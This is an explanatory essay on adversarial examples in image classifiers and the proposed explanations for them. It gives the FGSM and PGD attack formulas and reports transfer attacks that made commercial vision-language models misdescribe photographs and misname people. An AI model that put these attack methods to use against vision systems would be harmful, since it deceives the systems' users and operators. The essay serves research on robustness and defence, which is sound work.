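# Adversarial examples in image classifiers, and whether causally motivated training can prevent them

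## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although people would still give it the original label. Most of the research concerns images. For example, an attacker can change the colour values in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph "panda" will now label it "gibbon". Researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. Thousands of papers on attacks and defences have followed, but the problem is still unsolved. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision.

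In 2014 Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt proposed a remedy based on the theory of causation. A network alters images until its classification of them changes, people label the altered images, and the network is retrained on those labels. They hoped the network would learn to rely on the features of an image that cause its label and ignore those that are merely correlated with it. Evaluating this proposal requires some terms from image classification and a few from causation.

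### Images, classifiers and causes

A digital image is a list of numbers. A grey pixel takes one number, and a colour pixel takes three, for red, green and blue. Image files store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Researchers in this field often use three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane, with 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take them in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

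A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score per class. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. The function depends on the network's parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, written together as θ. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, L(θ, x, y), a single number that measures how badly the network does on image x with correct label y. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is near one, about 0.7 when it is one half, and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred.

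The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that can be changed. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. During training, these numbers are the network's parameters, and the procedure moves each one slightly against its slope to reduce the loss. One can also hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient, written ∇ₓL, shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the network's answer worse. Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training practical, computes it just as efficiently.

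Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. An attacker who wants the classifier to mislabel a picture of a cat looks for a nearby point on the other side of the boundary.

When the needle of a barometer drops, a storm often follows, so the reading and the weather correlate, and knowing one helps to predict the other. But the needle doesn't cause storms. Falling air pressure causes both, which makes it a confounder, a common cause of two things that correlate although neither causes the other. Pushing the needle down by hand is an intervention that changes the reading but not the weather, while changing the air pressure would change both. A training set of photographs and labels contains only observations, so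 a classifier can learn to rely on a feature that merely correlates with the label, like the needle, as easily as on a cause, like the pressure. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, repeat an old and admittedly apocryphal story about a network that was supposed to tell tanks from trucks in aerial photographs but had learned to recognize parking lots instead. Altering the pixels of an image is also an intervention, and one can compare its effect on a network's answer with its effect on a person's.

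### The definition and its budget

Let x be an image with correct label y, and let δ be a list of changes, one for each number in x. Salvatore and colleagues state the standard definition as two conditions on the altered image x + δ:

the class c with the highest p(c | x + δ) is not y, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here p(c | x + δ) is the probability that the network gives to class c, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under some norm (a rule for measuring the length of a list of numbers), and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The formula doesn't include the requirement that people would still call the altered image y. It uses the budget instead, on the assumption that nobody's judgement will change if ε is small enough. Much of the trouble with borderline cases comes from using the budget in place of human judgement.

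Two norms are the most common. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

A budget of ε = 8/255 under L∞, the most common setting for CIFAR-10, lets an attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness, about 3% of the range. A red value of 200, for example, may end up anywhere from 192 to 208, and all the other values in the image may change as well. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. Turning a single value from dark to full brightness has an L2 length of only 1, but it is more than thirty times the L∞ budget. The L∞ budget therefore permits a faint pattern across the whole image but not one bright dot, while an L2 budget of 1.74 would permit either.

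*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a principled way to set ε. An image file with 8 bits per value discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every change is smaller than that. The paper's panda image used ε = 0.007, which on that network's number scale matched the smallest step the file format can record. Most values of ε in use are larger and are set by convention. For MNIST, researchers allow as much as 0.3, because nearly all its pixels are either black or white and people can read the digits through a good deal of grey. For ImageNet, a common value is 4/255.

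### The first findings

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They set up the problem the other way round from the definition just given. Instead of fixing a budget and looking for an error, they chose the wrong answer they wanted, a class l, and looked for the smallest change that would produce it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1,

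where f(x) is the classifier's answer. Solving this exactly can be very difficult. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out the substitute that Szegedy and colleagues used, which is to minimise c · ‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, l). The first term penalises large changes, the second penalises any answer other than l, and the constant c sets the rate of exchange between them. A general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS) solves this for a given c, and a search over c then finds the value that gives the smallest change still reaching class l.

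Szegedy and colleagues published a randomly chosen set of altered but ordinary-looking photographs that a network trained on ImageNet classified as ostriches. On MNIST, altered digits with an average distortion of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while larger random noise left it at 51%. The size of the change therefore could not explain the errors, which depended on its direction in the space of images.

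They also found that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Images altered to fool one network fooled others much more often than images with random noise did. This held for networks with different designs, and even for networks trained on non-overlapping parts of the MNIST training set, so adversarial examples are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. Transfer also lets an attacker prepare images on their own network and use them against one they cannot access.

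### Two ways to compute one

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a formula that needs one gradient computation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss for the correct label y. Backpropagation then gives the slope of that loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker multiplies the sign of each slope by ε and adds the result to the image. In practice, the attacker then clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

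Ignoring the size of the slopes and using only their signs is the best choice under an L∞ budget if the loss is close to a straight line over such short distances. Each value can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so the loss rises most when every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises it. For example, if an image had three values with slopes 2, −0.5 and 0.1, moving them by +ε, −ε and +ε would raise the loss by 2.6ε, and no other permitted change would raise it more. With 150,528 values instead of three, many tiny contributions add up.

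With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this one step raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network, called a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for a convolutional network with ε = 0.3, where accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%.

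The single step fails when the loss curves within the budget, since the best direction at the start may be a poor one further on. Projected gradient descent, the method that Mądry and colleagues made standard, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Projected gradient descent starts at a random point within the budget around the original image. At each step, the attacker moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any image outside the budget to the nearest permitted one, which under L∞ means clipping each pixel value to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. After a set number of steps, the attacker may start again from another random point and keep the result with the highest loss. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending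 on its negative. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, and 20 steps for their hardest test.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. The paper also describes running the multi-step attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. From these experiments, the paper conjectures that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but it grants that the budget could still contain isolated points with much higher loss that gradient steps don't reach.

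### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. Both formulas above are untargeted, since they raise the loss for the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong answer t, such as the ostrich. Replacing y with t and the plus sign with a minus sign makes the formulas targeted, because each step then lowers the loss for t. Targeted success rates are lower because every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, but not the reverse.

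The attacker's knowledge matters as much. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients exactly. A black-box attacker has neither, but if the system accepts queries, they can submit altered images and use the scores to search by trial and error. Otherwise, they can compute the changes on an openly available surrogate network and hope that the changes also fool the target, which is called transfer. The CIFAR-10 network just mentioned scored 87.3% on unaltered images. Seven steps computed with full access reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same seven steps reduced it to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images. A defence may therefore look good against transferred images only because the surrogate was badly chosen.

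### Hard cases

Many of the inputs that make a classifier fail are not adversarial examples, and researchers disagree about which ones are. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests 36 vision models on random colour changes, geometric masks, rearranged objects, weather-like corruptions and artistic renderings, with no limit on the size of the changes, and classes all of these as adversarial attacks. This usage is defensible, but it groups together problems that call for different remedies.

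Random noise is not an adversarial example, because nobody chose it to make the model err. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with an average of zero has, on average, no component along any given direction, so most of it cancels out and barely changes the model's scores. They also found that training maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same size as their attack gave almost no protection. These networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% without such training.

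Blur and unusual backgrounds fall outside the definition for the same reason, though they can still cause errors. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a blur like that of frosted glass cuts accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4% for a model not trained on ImageNet's labels. A cow photographed on a beach may also be misclassified if the training pictures mostly showed cows on grass. These are distribution shifts, differences between training and test images that no attacker has optimised. But if someone tried hundreds of backgrounds on a particular network and kept the one that made it fail, the result would be an adversarial example.

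A visible sticker or stripe pattern counts as an adversarial example if somebody designed it to cause the error and people still recognise the object beneath. It changes the covered pixels completely, which puts it far outside any usual ε, so a network's accuracy at ε = 8/255 doesn't indicate how well it classifies images with stickers. Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people pictures overlaid with semi-transparent geometric masks and asked them to sort the pictures into ten classes. The participants stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest mask, while most of the models compared often became much less accurate, starting with the lightest mask. The masked pictures count as adversarial examples because the experimenters chose a mask configuration that had fooled some models especially often.

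In the physical world, such patterns are often easier to use than an invisible perturbation, which has to keep working despite the effects of the camera, distance and lighting. A recent physical attack affected distance estimates rather than class labels. The University of Florida reported in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system, which judges depth by comparing the views of two cameras, then placed part of the car closer than it was, enough to trigger braking. The stripes of an ordinary fence can also confuse such systems. The fence is an unintended hazard rather than an attack, but the underlying weakness is the same, and an engineer would want to fix both problems.

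The definition's reliance on human judgement also excludes images that people find ambiguous and images whose correct label has changed. If half of a group of readers call a scrawled digit a 4 and half call it a 9, it has no agreed label for the classifier to get wrong. An attacker who alters a clear 4 until readers split this way has therefore not made an adversarial example. A small change also doesn't count if it alters what people see. For instance, if a short stroke closes the top of a 4, a network that now answers "9" is right. Such changes in meaning are more likely when the attacker is allowed to alter the image more. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so that neither people nor any classifier could tell the images apart.

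The *Notes* describe work by Nguyen and colleagues, who evolved pictures that look like static or abstract art but that networks labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. These "fooling images" are a separate failure, because they are not altered versions of an original image and people would give them no label.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, built a subtler set. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures on which two attack-resistant classifiers gave opposite answers, and had ten people judge each of the 1,008 results. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Each of the four classifiers used in the search matched people in 48.6% to 51.3% of judgements on the pictures made to have it disagree with another. The average over the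 four had to be one half, because on every picture exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with the person. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These pictures are not adversarial examples either, because they have no original image and no perturbation budget, but they show that a network can keep its answer steady within ε and still draw its boundaries in places where people would not.

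### Current models

A classifier trained without any defence is as vulnerable as it was in 2013. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but none under a strong set of attacks at 8/255. Training against attacks much reduces this loss of accuracy but does not eliminate it. The most resistant of the four ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to generate their pictures drops from 79.7% to 62.3% accuracy at 4/255, and the least resistant drops from 71.0% to 42.2%.

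Many people now use image recognition through vision-language models, in which an image encoder processes a picture and passes the result to a language model that answers in sentences. The encoder is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, applied untargeted projected gradient descent to two openly available models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both became less accurate at answering questions about pictures. Llama's accuracy fell less, although it started lower, so accuracy on ordinary images did not predict resistance to the attack.

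Commercial models keep their parameters secret, so attackers rely on transfer, altering images to fool other networks and then using them on the commercial models. This often works. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives the example of a pizza photograph, altered on other networks, that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 all describe in terms of elephants and their natural surroundings. The largest recent test is by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. In August 2026 they altered 1,000 photographs so that five public encoders would represent each one similarly to a chosen other photograph, then asked five commercial models for short descriptions. On average 66.7% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 55.7% on one version of GPT-5.6 to 81.2% on Gemini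 3.7 Flash, with 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 value, and an attack counted as successful if GPT-4o rated the description at least half similar to that of the target photograph. Even so, the attacks were targeted, and the attackers could not inspect the models. Ordinary image processing also offers little protection. In a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

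In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) limited perturbations to 8/255 and used a task with a clear right answer, naming the person in a photograph. They altered a photograph of each of ten public figures nine times, once towards each of the others, and asked four commercial or openly released models who was shown in the 90 resulting images. The models failed to give the right name in 84% to 96% of cases and gave the attackers' chosen name in 22% to 54%. Some of the failures to give the right name may come from models that are poor at naming people even without an attack. That is less likely to explain the answers that matched the attackers' choice, because a model that was merely poor at naming people would be unlikely to give that particular name out of nine wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how little an attacker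 needs, so they deliberately used existing methods, combining plain projected gradient descent against public image encoders with a transfer technique from 2016.

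## Why small perturbations change a classifier's answer

Adversarial examples can transfer from one network to another, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the second network may even give an altered image the same wrong label as the first. This counts against the idea that training leaves each network with its own random faults in places where it saw no data. An explanation also has to account for why the perturbations are so small and why they look like noise rather than the class the network assigns. No single explanation is generally accepted, and several could be true together.

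### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest mechanism. A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the products, and picks a class according to whether the total is above or below a threshold:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If an attacker adds δ to the image, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. As in the fast gradient sign method, the best choice under an L∞ budget is δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), which makes each product ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible shift is therefore

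ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average absolute weight. The budget ε is the same however many numbers the image has, but the shift grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the worst-case shift is 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the attacker chose the signs by tossing a coin, most of the products would cancel, and the typical shift would be ε · m · √n, or about 0.017. Both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount, but the worst-case one moves the score √3,072 ≈ 55 times as far. If most images score within half a unit of the threshold, the attack can flip nearly all of them, while random noise flips hardly any. With the same weights, an ImageNet image of 150,528 numbers would allow a shift of about 47. In practice, weights tend to be smaller when there are more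 inputs. If the L2 norm of the weights stays fixed, the shift grows only with √n.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them largely from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same arithmetic should therefore work on deep networks, and the success of their one-step attack, which treats the loss as linear, supports this. A logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under the attack at ε = 0.25. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87% of images at ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers. If the loss curved sharply over such distances, a single step would fail much more often.

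Linearity can't be the whole explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object that some adversarial examples lie where the classifier is far from linear, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out more robust. The linearity argument also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training puts weight on patterns that mean nothing to people. For the 3s and 7s, the best perturbation is the pattern of signs of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person wouldn't readily connect that pattern with either digit, even though the model fits the data well.

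### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues answer that those patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has changed every image in the worst way the budget allows:

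average of [ the minimum over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Suppose a faint stripe pattern were 0.01 brighter than average in most cat pictures and 0.01 darker in most dog pictures. A network could detect the pattern reliably by averaging over hundreds of pixels, and an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 could reverse it in any picture without anyone noticing. Changes that small can't remove a cat's ears. Ordinary training favors features that lower the loss, regardless of whether they are robust.

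Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments to show that real image collections contain such features. In the first, they used a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on worst-case perturbed images that keep their original labels. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random, altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last hidden layer, and gave it x's label. Patterns that did not affect this layer stayed roughly as they were in the randomly chosen image, so they no longer predicted the label. They then trained a new network on the altered images without adversarial training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

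| How Ilyas and colleagues trained the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

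Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the robust accuracy of the network trained on rebuilt images by at most about two points. Ordinary training on suitable data can therefore produce a fairly robust network, so the training procedure alone does not explain why classifiers are vulnerable. But training on the rebuilt images provides only part of the robustness that adversarial training does.

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then added a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 to every training image, so that the network would assign the image to a randomly chosen class, and labeled the image with that class. To a person, the new collection looks like ordinary pictures with mostly wrong labels. A second network, trained only on this collection, classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.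 Because the classes were chosen at random, only the perturbations connected the pictures to their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of those classes.

In a stricter version, the target depended on the original class, so every dog had the label "frog" and a dog's shape predicted "frog" perfectly in training. A network that relied on shapes would have called the dogs in the test set frogs and got nearly everything wrong, but the network in the experiment got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with the first version and 64.4% with the stricter one.

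These features would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the wrongly labelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made using the original network.

People may be able to make some sense of such patterns, although Ilyas and colleagues call them incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance.

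### Objections to the feature account

Several researchers repeated the wrong-label experiment and proposed other explanations for its result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that a perturbation towards class t might also leave a faint trace of that class's robust features, such as a hint of its shape. When labels are random, the visible content of the pictures doesn't predict them, so a classifier can benefit from learning even a faint trace. Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this effect. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this explanation for random targets, but pointed to the stricter version of the experiment, in which the robust features strongly favour the wrong answer and a faint trace can't outweigh them.

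Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unperturbed images, all with wrong labels, and it still did well on the normal test set. He concluded that the original experiment was a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis. If a mediocre network labels a horse on grass "frog" because frog pictures tend to be green, a second network trained on that label can learn to associate green with frogs. This helps on normal images only because green does predict frogs there. Their reply seems right, and it makes Wallace's result evidence for their hypothesis.

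The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. To the usual loss for a targeted attack on a network f, Nakkiran added a second term, the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

Minimising the sum gives an image that fools f while the other ten still classify it correctly. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, against 99.6% for ordinary projected gradient descent. But only 0.8% of its images also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. When Nakkiran repeated the wrong-label experiment, a network trained on the ordinary attack's images reached 23.7% accuracy on the normal test set, and one trained on images from his attack reached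 2.5%. The second network had learned the wrong labels and put 75.9% of test images in the class next to their own.

Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile patterns to learn. Its images are all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness would withstand an L∞ budget of 0.9. A network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image at a budget of 0.01. Training for a single pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the fragility in this case came from fitting the wrong labels.

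Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claimed that fixing faults such as overfitting won't be enough, because the useful features will remain. They add that Nakkiran's images don't fool other networks, and that training on them doesn't help a network classify ordinary images, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features. Both points hold, but allowing for other causes is a large concession, because an attacker with full access to a network can exploit those too. A network that no longer relied on any non-robust feature might therefore still be easy to fool.

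Nakkiran also considers the formal definition empty, because every data set has non-robust features under it. Ilyas and colleagues admit that it includes artificial cases, such as a robust feature added to a fragile and useless one. The wrong-label experiment rules these out, because a new network trained on images with the useless part reversed would learn nothing about normal images. The case for non-robust features therefore depends much more on the experiments than on the definition.

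### A decision boundary close to every image

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains the same facts by the position of the decision boundary. Almost any random list of 3,072 numbers looks like static when displayed as an image. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and researchers often picture them as lying on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than that space. Training corrects a network's answers only on this surface and doesn't constrain them elsewhere.

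The surface can be pictured as a flat sheet floating in a room, with red and blue points scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that training first moves the boundary between the colours quickly until it lies almost flat against the whole sheet, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect. In a second, slower phase, the boundary develops shallow dimples, dipping just below the red points and rising just above the blue ones. Each point is then on its correct side, but a tiny step straight up or down crosses the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it leads off the sheet, not along it towards pictures of the other class.

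In two and three dimensions, Shamir and colleagues could plot the boundary during training and watch both phases. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. They also approximated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs it, and restricted attacks to directions along or off this surface. Attacks along the surface had to move images 3.6 times as far as unrestricted attacks did on MNIST, 6.2 times as far on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times as far on ImageNet, while attacks off the surface had to move them at most 3% farther. The perturbations along the surface looked meaningful; one opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, and another painted a plane's surroundings blue, as if it were a ship at sea.

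These measurements support the model less than they seem to. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, nearly every direction leads away from a surface of 128 dimensions. The paper calculates that the ratio of a random vector's length to the length of its projection onto the surface should be 4.9 for CIFAR-10, 6.5 for ImageNet and 7 for MNIST. For actual adversarial perturbations the ratios were 5.6, 5.5 and 3.7. Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations avoided the surface more than chance would predict, and those on MNIST kept closer to it. The greater length of attacks confined to the surface is hardly independent evidence either, because if the network is nearly linear over such short distances, confining an attack to the surface should lengthen it by about the same ratio, as it does. The autoencoder is also only a rough guide to the surface, since its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.9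 away from the originals in L2 distance, while the perturbations were about 0.3 long.

Shamir and colleagues have their own explanation for the wrong-label experiment. The perturbed images form a slightly displaced sheet, with cats pushed down through the boundary and the other class pushed up. A new network that fits this sheet with the wrong labels ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first, so it classifies normal images correctly. They don't think this contradicts the non-robust features explanation. It leaves unexplained why adversarial examples transfer between networks of different designs, but they hope the shared shape of the image surface will turn out to be the reason.

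### Rare errors in a high-dimensional space

Adversarial examples can also occur on the data surface itself. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a task whose correct answer is always known. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space that lies on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to decide which. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a gradient attack that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so its true class could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

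Errors can be extremely rare and still lie near almost every point because of how spheres behave in many dimensions. Pick any direction as north. In 500 dimensions nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, since the height of a random point is typically only 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface therefore reaches down almost to the equator. A known theorem establishes that, among all regions of a given size, a cap is on average the farthest from the other points. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

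Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For an error rate of one in ten million, it is 5.2/22.4, or about 0.23. Reducing errors 100,000-fold only slightly more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and all came close to this limit whenever their error rate was high enough to measure.

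On the spheres, then, a few errors are enough to make a network vulnerable. The result also shows that adversarial examples can lie on the data surface, so not every explanation needs the dimpled manifold. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a network suited to the task on unlimited data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the same kind of network made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was badly warped in most directions.

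The limit matters much less for photographs, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, and its errors were an L2 distance of 1.3 from a typical image. They then constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away on average. The geometry of MNIST would thus allow a classifier with about the same error rate to be five times as robust.

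Other theorems extend the argument to cubes and balls. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises results on evenly spread data, where any division into a few sizeable classes leaves most points close to another class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives a version by Shafahi and colleagues for images in a cube. The probability that an image is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, is at least

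1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube counts as 1. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image may move by 8/255, ε is 1.74 and the bound is about 1 − 0.000007 · U. It guarantees something only if U is below roughly 146,000. That sounds generous, but a class whose images used only half the available range in just 18 of their 3,072 numbers would already exceed it, since 2¹⁸ is 262,144. Real images are far more concentrated than that. Ilyas and colleagues add that people can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard data sets, which a theorem about every possible classifier can't accommodate if it applies to those data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) judges, too, that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

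### More features than dimensions

The most recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 512 units outputs 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in this space, and that a layer can hold many more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it works because any one image contains only a few features, so the directions need not be exactly at right angles.

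The cost is interference. If feature i has direction vᵢ (a vector of length one) and strength aᵢ, the network's reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

The sum is usually small, because most of the strengths are zero and the rest partly cancel, but an attacker can make it large. If 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.05 raises the reading for the target by 0.5, even though nothing in the picture resembles the target. This is the linearity argument applied inside the network, and the overlap gives a reason why the weights would respond to irrelevant patterns. The overlap would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since they combine many unrelated features.

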